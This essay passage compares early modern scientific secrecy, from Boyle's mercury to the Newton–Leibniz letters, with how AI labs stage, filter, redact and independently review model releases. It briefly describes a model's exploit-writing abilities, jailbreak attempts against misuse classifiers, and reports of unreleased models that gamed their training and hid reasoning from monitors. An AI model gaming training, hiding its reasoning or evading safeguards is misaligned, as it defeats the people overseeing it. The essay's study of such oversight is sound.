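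It was reasonable for Boyle and Newton to take transmutation seriously. Nobody in 1676 had a theory of the elements that ruled it out, and Boyle's own view, that all bodies consist of the same matter in different arrangements, made it seem possible. A period of silence was arguably prudent. Their mistake, if they made one, was to assume more than Boyle had shown. He had tested the heat thoroughly, with controls and witnesses, but the harm depended on a second step, from hot mercury to manufactured gold, and the paper offered no evidence for it. An AI laboratory can make the same mistake if it carefully measures what a model can do and then assumes, without testing the remaining steps, that this could lead to a disaster.

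### GPT-2 and the first staged release

AI developers have mostly used a different kind of partial publication, called staged release. They give access in steps, starting with a few users or a weaker version, and widen it as they learn more about the risks. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, the language model at issue in the dispute that Shevlane and Dafoe examined.

Boyle had kept the method secret and let selected people handle the product. OpenAI did nearly the opposite. In February 2019 it published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked and what it could do, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and finally the full model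 on 5 November.

OpenAI and its partners studied the risks between stages of the release, and Irene Solaiman and colleagues described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Its detector identified about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on without other checks. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already released.

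The stages therefore produced measurements that nobody had in February, but they did not show whether the delay had prevented any harm. OpenAI would have seen no misuse whether its caution had worked or the danger had been small from the start.

OpenAI also did not control how long the delay lasted. The two students at Brown University released their copy of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and estimated that repeating their work would cost about $50,000 in computing. Most of the information they needed was in OpenAI's paper. A developer who publishes the method and withholds only the trained model delays others for as long as it takes someone to raise the money and do the training.

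### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of abilities it had measured, whereas OpenAI had mostly been guessing about what people might do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, announced that the company would not make the model generally available, largely because the model was skilled at finding and attacking weaknesses in software. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use it, and only for cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

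Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before that, the company had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken with an earlier model. Anthropic decided against general release at its own discretion. The decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risks.

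The main evidence comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes between finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker might use, and writing an exploit, a program that uses it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits. Given flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control on 29 more attempts. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the test did not threaten people who kept their browsers up to date.

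A second test used roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash a model could cause in each run, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. In about 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed.

The staff then looked for flaws that nobody had reported. Mythos Preview found some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs in that search cost nearly $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them.

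The most troubling evidence came from engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training, who asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. This matters for release because it means an attacker would not need much expertise. These are anecdotes from inside one company, however, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how often such requests failed.

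Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They pointed to fuzzers, programs that feed other software random input until it crashes. People had feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers later became an ordinary defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues worried about the period before defenders caught up. When they wrote, the software's maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that the model had found. Giving defenders the model first would let them start securing the most important systems before similarly capable models became widely available.

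The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the chosen users, thought the risks were credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off. He also quoted Anthropic's longer-term plan to let its customers use models of this class "at scale" once the company could detect and block the models' most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic withheld the model but disclosed how it had used it. Carlini and colleagues described the instructions and the general set-up, which were simple. Someone with a comparable model could have copied them, and a rival without one learned that such a model was possible and what it could do. Boyle's arrangement with Brouncker more closely matches the partners' access. Brouncker could use the mercury without learning how to make it, much as Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview without being able to build such a model.

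### From selected partners to everyone

The restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that on 9 June the company released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had new safeguards. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, went to the existing partners.

Fable 5 relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told of the switch. The classifiers also screened for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic chose cautious settings. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but most requests about biology or chemistry went to the weaker model,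 including those from researchers with good reasons for asking.

Nine weeks was not long enough to repair everything that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic waited up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to publish the details, so a flaw reported in April could still have been secret, and perhaps unrepaired, in June. General release was therefore safe only if the classifiers worked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives an example of what they had to block. In a recent test, Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. At that speed, an attacker can use a flaw before most people have installed the repair.

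Before the launch, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user bypass the safeguards entirely, and had found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief testing. On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models after the US government imposed export controls on them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted the order. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

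That figure is weak evidence about techniques that nobody had tried yet. A filtered release puts the model's full ability behind a barrier that anyone with an account can test, and one successful technique may expose much of that ability. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least add a new barrier or turn the model off, as Anthropic did. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had copied it, just as Boyle could not have recalled a printed recipe.

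Access to the less restricted version then widened in steps. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published on 21 August, Anthropic announced that it had put the model into its own security product and promised to add it to other firms' defence tools. By 9 November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the newest Mythos model through two verification programmes, while everyone could use the matching Fable model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Axios reported in June that OpenAI also reserved unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber abilities for vetted researchers and partners.

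Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved the classifiers that catch misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one such model while it strengthened its monitoring.

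In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay, which postpones the creation of a model rather than the public release of a finished one. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping development altogether both infeasible and undesirable.

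### Models that may never come out

Staged release assumes that full release will eventually follow, but some people at the leading companies now doubt that it will. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), for *AI employees sound alarm*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

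The report has too many sources to be easily dismissed as one person's grievance, but their number does not show how common these views are. Some of the people Mills spoke to feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

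The spokesperson was right, because a company keeps running a model it has not released, whereas Boyle's recipe had no effect while it lay in a drawer. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Her sources also described models that gamed their training and hid their reasoning from the people who monitored them. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but it does not protect anyone from what the model does on the company's own computers, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice a problem.

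Companies that keep a model internal may still publish what it produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that found it. This proof was unlikely to harm anyone, but every competitor and government could infer from it roughly how capable the hidden model was. One solution that some people suggested to Mills would make this arrangement permanent, with the strongest models staying inside the companies and outsiders benefiting only through particular products. The companies would then keep the models' full abilities for themselves, as an alchemist who could make gold might have done.

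### A paper with its dangerous details under lock

Scientists have recently tried to solve the problem that Boyle left to Oldenburg, which was how to let qualified people see the details without printing them for everyone. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues did so in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, to prevent people from buying the genetic instructions for a toxin. The researchers, led from Microsoft, asked whether AI tools for designing proteins could alter a dangerous protein so much that the software would miss it.

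The researchers did the work entirely on computers. Starting from 72 proteins of concern, they generated more than 70,000 altered versions and ran them through four screening programs. The programs differed widely and could not detect the altered versions reliably. The researchers kept this finding confidential while they worked with the software's makers and DNA companies to improve the programs. Afterwards, the programs caught on average 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

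The phrase "seemed most likely" reflects a computer estimate of which altered proteins would still function, since the researchers made none of the dangerous ones. They established that the screening had a gap, but how many harmful proteins could have passed through it remains uncertain, just as Boyle's witnesses established the heat and left the question of gold open. The researchers still had a much better reason to act than Newton did, because they had tested the screening and found that it failed. The repair was also a small burden compared with the possible harm, and it was worth making even if most of the altered proteins would have been useless.

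The published paper describes the problem, the general approach and the overall results. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by how hazardous they are. Applicants for access must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and biosecurity specialists review each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

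An attacker can learn even from the open part that publicly available design tools could defeat the screening of the time, that some screening programs were weaker than others, and that the improved ones still missed about 3 per cent of the most worrying versions. A DNA company that had not updated its software became a more attractive target when the paper appeared. The researchers reduced this risk by arranging for the software to be improved before they published.

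The tiers also add a risk that full secrecy avoids, since any approved reader could leak the files or have them stolen. But they let a sceptical specialist obtain the data and check whether the researchers were wrong. Boyle's readers had no such procedure. A chemist who doubted that his mercury was dangerous could write to Oldenburg, but Oldenburg had already asked in print that nobody trouble Boyle with questions.

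## Choosing who decides, and checking their interests

Boyle asked for advice about his mercury but kept the decision for himself. Half a century earlier, in *New Atlantis*, the English lawyer and philosopher Francis Bacon had imagined giving such decisions to a committee of researchers. He seems to have written the story in 1624, and his chaplain, William Rawley, published it in 1627, the year after Bacon died. In it, European sailors reach an unknown island in the Pacific and hear about its research college, Solomon's House.

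In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, twelve members of Salomon's House travel abroad under the names of other nations and bring back books and reports of experiments. The members meet to decide which of their inventions to publish, and all of them swear an oath to conceal the rest. A senior member says that they reveal some of these secrets to the state, "and some not." Bacon had served the Crown for most of his life, but the researchers he described could keep a weapon from their own king.

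Such a committee has the advantage that its members understand the inventions and no inventor rules alone on his own work. Salomon's House also gives the inventor of anything valuable a statue and a generous reward, so he has less reason to sell his invention. But Bacon gave no test for what the members should conceal, and no outsider in the story could discover whether they had concealed something for their own benefit. He knew this problem from his own career. In 1621 the House of Lords removed him as Lord Chancellor after he admitted taking gifts from people whose cases he was judging. He insisted that the gifts had never changed a judgment, and nobody could tell from the judgments alone whether he was right.

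### A letter in Oldenburg's hands

The Royal Society's founders admired Bacon, but they never set up his committee. Their secretary, Henry Oldenburg, was the main person who decided what passed from a discoverer to everyone else. He had first worked in London as a diplomatic agent for his native Bremen, and had then tutored Boyle's nephew. The historian A. Rupert Hall counts more than two hundred of his correspondents in *English Medicine in the Royal Society's Correspondence*. About eighty lived in the British Isles, and the others were spread from India to Iceland.

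Oldenburg usually saw letters about natural philosophy before any other fellow did. He read them, translated them if necessary, and chose what to present at the weekly meeting. Parker (2006), in *Henry Oldenburg and the Philosophical Transactions*, lists presenting letters among his duties, along with recording the minutes and overseeing the clerk. The fellows discussed what they heard and might ask someone to repeat an experiment. The clerk then copied letters into one set of books and papers into another, with dates that could later support a claim to priority.

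Oldenburg also forwarded questions and sent back the answers. In October 1670 the French scholar Pierre Daniel Huet wrote to him that a dog's bladder still filled after its ureters, the tubes from the kidneys, were tied off, which suggested that urine had some other route. Oldenburg replied in January that the physician Edmund King had blocked the ureters properly and no urine had entered the bladder. Six years later Oldenburg passed letters between Newton and Leibniz in the same way.

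Finally, Oldenburg decided what to print. In September 1668, Nathaniel Fairfax, a physician in Suffolk, told him about a woman who had swallowed two bullets to cure pain in her bowels and later passed one in her urine. Fairfax thought the case strengthened his suspicion that an unknown passage led from the stomach to the bladder. Oldenburg printed part of the letter a month later. London's anatomists noticed the mistake, and the following April Fairfax apologised for his "sorry weakness." A more cautious editor might have saved him the embarrassment, but printing the mistake let people who knew better correct it.

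On 1 March 1665 the Society's governing Council ordered that some of its members should review the *Transactions* and that the Council should license it for printing. The Council therefore had formal authority to stop any issue, but in practice, Hall writes, Oldenburg "wholly controlled" the journal. He also decided, without asking the Council, whom to write to, which passages to copy for them and what to leave out.

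Outsiders could easily mistake Oldenburg's choices for the Society's. Robert Wittie, a physician who promoted the mineral waters at Scarborough, thanked the "noble gentlemen of the Royal Society" for taking notice of his work. Hall suspects that Wittie did not realise he owed the notice to Oldenburg. An author whom Oldenburg left out could have made the same mistake and blamed the Society.

### The Tower, 1667

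England imprisoned Oldenburg over his foreign letters during its war with the Dutch. In June 1667 a Dutch fleet sailed up the River Medway, burned several warships and towed away the English flagship. On 20 June Lord Arlington, the secretary of state, signed a warrant committing Oldenburg to the Tower of London for dangerous designs and practices. Samuel Pepys, a naval official and fellow of the Society, wrote in his diary on 25 June that the offence was "writing newes to a virtuoso in France," and added that it had become unsafe to write almost anything.

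The Society's charter expressly allowed it to correspond with foreigners on philosophical subjects, but this did not protect its secretary, Oldenburg, from confinement. He seems to have put some criticism of the conduct of the war into his letters. He never stood trial, and Arlington's office released him on 26 August, after the two countries had made peace. In early September he told Boyle that his confinement had taught him who his real friends were. Hall reports that, by Oldenburg's account, only the physician Thomas Sydenham spoke ill of him.

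People had some reason to suspect Oldenburg, because he dealt in political news. According to Wikipedia, he supplied intelligence to Joseph Williamson, who worked under Arlington. A correspondent in Paris who sent him a comet observation and some court gossip could not know which parts would go to the Society and which to the government. Arlington could not easily tell what Oldenburg was sending in return. Nobody has shown that Oldenburg betrayed anything to the Dutch, and his release without trial suggests that Arlington had no serious case.

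The arrest also showed how much the Society relied on one man. In July an issue of the *Transactions* came out without Oldenburg, containing a report on blood transfusion in which the French physician Jean Denis claimed the idea for France. Once free, Oldenburg suppressed the issue and in September published another with the same number, defending the English claim. He may well have been right about transfusion, but he had replaced part of the printed record on his own judgement, and readers abroad had few ways to object except by writing to him.

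### The watch dispute, 1675

Eight years later the accusation came from inside the Society and concerned money. Pocket watches of the time could gain or lose many minutes a day. Attaching a thin spring to the balance, the wheel whose swings regulate the watch, made those swings much more even. Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician working in Paris, told Oldenburg early in 1675 that he had made such a watch, and Oldenburg printed the description in the *Transactions* that March. Huygens also offered the English patent rights to Oldenburg or the Society, and Oldenburg began seeking the patent.

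Hooke was furious and accused Oldenburg of passing his secrets to Huygens. He had worked on springs for watches since about 1658 and had lectured on them in the 1660s. He and the clockmaker Thomas Tompion made a watch for Charles II, engraved with a claim that Hooke had invented the design in 1658. In the autumn of 1675, he told his side in a postscript to his book on helioscopes, instruments for viewing the sun. In *Lampas*, a book about lamps published the next year, he attacked Oldenburg's honesty and described him as a man who traded in intelligence.

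Oldenburg answered in the *Transactions* in October 1675. He conceded that Hooke had had some watches of this kind made years before, but said that none had succeeded and that Hooke had never printed a description. The Council did not respond until 20 November 1676, when it declared that it had known nothing about the publication of *Lampas*, although the Society's own printer had produced it. It added that Oldenburg had behaved "faithfully and honestly in the management of the Intelligence of the Royal Society." Oldenburg printed the declaration in his own journal.

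The evidence mostly clears Oldenburg of leaking Hooke's idea to Huygens. In 1665 Robert Moray, a courtier and one of the Royal Society's founders, had written to Huygens that Hooke was proposing to regulate watches with a spring. If Huygens took anything from Hooke, he could have got it from Moray ten years before the quarrel. Hooke's claim to have had the idea early is also well supported. A note dated 23 June 1670, found among his papers in 2006, describes a demonstration of a balance-controlled watch to the Society. But making a watch that keeps good time takes more than the idea, and Huygens may have done it without help.

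The Council had judged Oldenburg's honesty but not his conflict of interest, which was the more useful question. He stood to profit from the English patent while he was choosing what to print about the invention and reviewing a rival's claim to it. He could have acted in good faith and still treated Huygens more generously than he would have without the patent. The Council was not disinterested either. Its president, Brouncker, had discussed a patent with Hooke in the 1660s that would have given him a share of the profits, but Hooke rejected the terms. Neither Hooke nor Oldenburg ever secured a patent for the watch.

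Oldenburg probably found the offer hard to refuse because he needed money. He had worked for the Society for years before it paid him a regular salary, and the *Transactions* earned him little. The Society had given him great responsibility as its gatekeeper, but not enough income to turn down gifts from the people whose letters he handled.

### Companies that review themselves

An AI company usually decides for itself what to publish, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee of board members that can delay a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about its record in a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up models on many other occasions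 by asking questions. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has some effect, but OpenAI has not told the public when or why the committee requested the two delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether two was too many or too few.

Evidence from insiders is rarer, but some of Google DeepMind's own researchers have described commercial reasons for delaying publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on the company's publication rules after speaking to seven current and former research scientists. They described tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces text and images. One said he could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. The newspaper's sources also said the company had held back research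 that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a competitor's.

DeepMind answered that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The sources were anonymous, and researchers may resent a company that has delayed their papers. Still, several people independently described the same embargo and DeepMind did not deny it, so the report of commercial delays is credible, though it does not show that every delay was commercial. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. An employee said the company feared seeming hostile to a competitor, while a person close to the company said that it routinely published security research after giving the affected firm time to fix the problems. A reader who knew only that the paper had not appeared could not tell which explanation was right.

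### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders see some of what it withholds. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving six people from METR employee-like access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions.

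Anthropic explained in the announcement that it was not publishing everything itself because some of the information, such as details of computing power and training, "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive." It did not say which reason applied to which information. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

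METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or strike out any part of it. Anthropic used neither power, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But they had seen nothing beyond the company's internal risk report, so the review drew on little secret evidence that Anthropic could have removed.

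### The November report

The next assessment was a harder test of the newer arrangement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change came from using AI to do the research. METR had about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had earlier, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI.

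For this report, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could state that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's main conclusions stayed in the report, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In response, METR listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redacted evidence hard to describe without revealing it.

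The public therefore has METR's verdict and part of the case for it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data, that might stop the acceleration. METR found no such bottlenecks. This is among the most important claims in the report, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

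Anthropic's reason can be both sincere and commercial. Suppose the redacted pages explain how its staff use AI to speed up research. A competitor who read them could catch up, which would cost Anthropic money. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive had argued in September, the competitor's progress would also make the world less safe. A company that cared only about profit or only about safety would redact those pages, so readers can't tell from the redactions whether Anthropic had one motive or both.

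Outsiders can learn more from cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions. A technique for detecting deceptive models might help competitors' products but would also make them safer, so a company motivated mainly by safety should publish it. An embarrassing estimate may have no technical use, so a company that only wants to avoid speeding up its rivals has no reason to hide it.

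One discrepancy in Anthropic's August risk report comes close to the second case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

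A competitor could hardly have trained a better model by learning that Anthropic was unsure whether its speed-up was slightly below or above two, so the omission is hard to defend as protection against rivals. It may have been careless drafting, since the private estimate favoured a figure below two, but it made the company look further from its threshold than it believed it might be.

Anthropic also had a financial interest. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors might be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast, so the unwelcome finding doesn't prove that Anthropic put honesty ahead of the sale. Permission to publish the headline is reassuring about METR's freedom to state a conclusion, but much less informative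 about why Anthropic removed the evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI limited both what its assessors could see and what they could publish. In September, Altman had promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work on the company's premises: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

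Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. These are serious projects by capable organisations, but the evaluators have narrower access than an employee would. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the programme but reached the same conclusion.

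Restricting an assessor's access is harder to notice than redacting its report. METR had seen the evidence Anthropic removed, so it could tell readers about the removal. An assessor kept out of part of a company does not know what it missed there. Apollo Research therefore insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI agreed, so readers will at least learn where Apollo could not look.

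### When the government decides

American AI companies now have less freedom than Solomon's House, which could refuse to tell the state about an invention. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication *Lawfare* described the result as a licensing system in practice.

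A government can restrain every company at once, does not compete with them for customers, and may know about threats that laboratory staff do not. These are good reasons to give it some say over releases. But officials have interests of their own. A security agency may want to use a newly discovered attack before anyone repairs the flaw, and a politician may want to favour one company or avoid blame for an accident. Arlington could imprison Oldenburg within days of a humiliating naval defeat, and he never had to show the public what the letters contained.

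The June decisions are almost as hard to examine. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Unlike Oldenburg's imprisonment, the order had a concrete result, since Anthropic's models came back with a new safeguard after less than three weeks. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials needed to withdraw the models from everyone to get that safeguard without seeing the evidence the officials relied on.

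### What would make a gatekeeper easier to trust

The most developed remedy is to have an outside reviewer read the unredacted version. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the full text in March, and the published review addressed the redactions as well as the argument. The reviewer can tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports the visible conclusion. That would catch a company that was bluffing, much as Brouncker's test with Boyle's mercury ruled out a fraud. It is less useful for finding out why a company hid something, because a reviewer who has read the full text still has to guess at the motive.

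The reviewer also becomes a gatekeeper. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it holds competitors' secrets, as Oldenburg did with Hooke and Huygens. It takes more precautions than he did. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they also mean that few people, even inside METR, can check a colleague's judgement.

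Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, would rely less on the reviewer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. She also wants competitors to learn from one another's safety practices. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but the November report shows how much they can limit outside scrutiny. The evidence that would best let outsiders judge METR's work was also what Anthropic most wanted to keep from other developers. Her proposal works better for safety methods, which companies have less excuse to hide.

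Where full publication is impossible, it would help to log the reasons for redactions. Each time a company redacts a passage, it could record whether the passage would help attackers, help competitors, expose someone's private information or break a contract. The company would then have to identify the particular paragraph that "could accelerate other AI developers." The log wouldn't prove the company's motive, but a reviewer could test its entries. For example, if a company removes a figure as dangerous and promotes it to investors the next month, the entry was probably false.

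The company should not be the only keeper of the log. Oldenburg wrote the Society's minutes during the years when Hooke said he had shown his inventions there. After Oldenburg died in 1677, Hooke became a secretary himself, went through the minutes and complained that they left out his work. Each man had controlled the record while he had a stake in its contents. A copy given to someone else on the day of each decision would have helped both men more than the Council's certificate of good character.

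Disclosing interests takes little effort and should be routine, but it solves less than people hope. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though it discloses that it accepts free model access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. It could lose that access if it published a harsh report. Readers who know this can look for signs that it was lenient, and METR's willingness to say that Anthropic had understated its acceleration is some evidence against leniency. Disclosure by Anthropic itself adds almost nothing, since everybody already knows that it sells AI models. Oldenburg's interest in the watch patent was also not much of a secret by the end of 1675, and he went on printing articles about the dispute.

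When someone's interest is that obvious, it is better to let someone else decide. The Council could have asked a fellow with no stake in watches to handle the letters from Huygens. An AI company could likewise let an arbitrator who has no shares in it or contract with it settle disputed redactions, with power to overrule the company when the only harm is embarrassment or lost sales. Anthropic could still protect a technique that makes dangerous research faster, but it would have to persuade the arbitrator that the passage contained one. Mowshowitz suggests the blunter method of having Congress subpoena the full report. That would overcome a company's refusal, but it would give the evidence to politicians, who leak information and have their own interest in winning elections.

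## Choosing whom to tell: colleagues, defenders and governments

A laboratory that keeps a finding from the public must still decide whom to tell. A colleague can check the work, the makers of a flawed product can fix it, and a government can make others act. But anyone the laboratory tells may leak or misuse the finding, and may later disagree with the laboratory about what they told each other.

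### What Newton told Leibniz

In May 1676 Leibniz, then in Paris, asked Oldenburg for the proof of two infinite series, both Newton's, that a Danish visitor had brought from London. An infinite series is a sum of endlessly many terms, and adding more of them brings the total closer to the value wanted. Oldenburg and the mathematician John Collins persuaded Newton to reply, and he wrote two long letters, dated 13 June and 24 October, for Oldenburg to forward.

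Newton was generous about series. He gave Leibniz his binomial theorem, a rule for writing roots and fractions as series. For the curve of a circle, y = √(1 − x²), the rule gives:

y = 1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − x⁶/16 − …

Mathematicians knew that the area under the curve y = xⁿ, measured from zero to x, is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). Anyone with Newton's series could therefore find the area under the circle term by term, which gives x − x³/6 − x⁵/40 − x⁷/112 and so on. In June Newton stated the rule for his series without explaining how he had found it. Leibniz asked, and in October Newton told him that he had started from work on areas by the Oxford mathematician John Wallis and guessed the pattern connecting Wallis's results.

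Newton was much less open about his method of fluxions, a general way of calculating how fast a quantity changes. It solved the same kinds of problem as the calculus Leibniz was developing. He told Leibniz some of what the method could do, such as drawing tangents to curves, but hid its foundation in an anagram. Two days after finishing the October letter, he told Oldenburg not to let anyone print his mathematical papers without his permission.

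Leibniz spent about ten days in London that October, and Collins, who collected mathematical manuscripts, let him read *De analysi*, a treatise that Newton had written in 1669 but had not published. Leibniz copied passages about series but took no notes on the parts closest to calculus, probably because he did not need them. His own manuscripts show that he had worked out the essentials of his calculus in Paris a year earlier. Collins does not seem to have told Newton what he had shown Leibniz.

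Slow delivery added to the confusion. Newton's June letter reached Leibniz only in late August. Leibniz answered within days, but Newton thought Leibniz had spent about six weeks on the reply. Oldenburg did not send Newton's October letter until the following May. Leibniz then replied with a frank account of his own calculus, and Newton never answered. Oldenburg died a few months later, and Collins died in 1683.

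Both men who had handled the papers were dead by the time the quarrel over priority began. Leibniz published the rules of his calculus in 1684 without mentioning Newton, who had not yet published anything about fluxions. From 1699 Newton's supporters hinted, and later openly charged, that Leibniz had copied Newton. Leibniz appealed to the Royal Society, but Newton was now its president. In 1712 the Society's committee decided for Newton, who secretly drafted much of its report. The letters and Collins's papers showed that Leibniz had had access to some of Newton's work. But nobody in London had seen Leibniz's Paris manuscripts, which later convinced historians that he had made the discovery independently.

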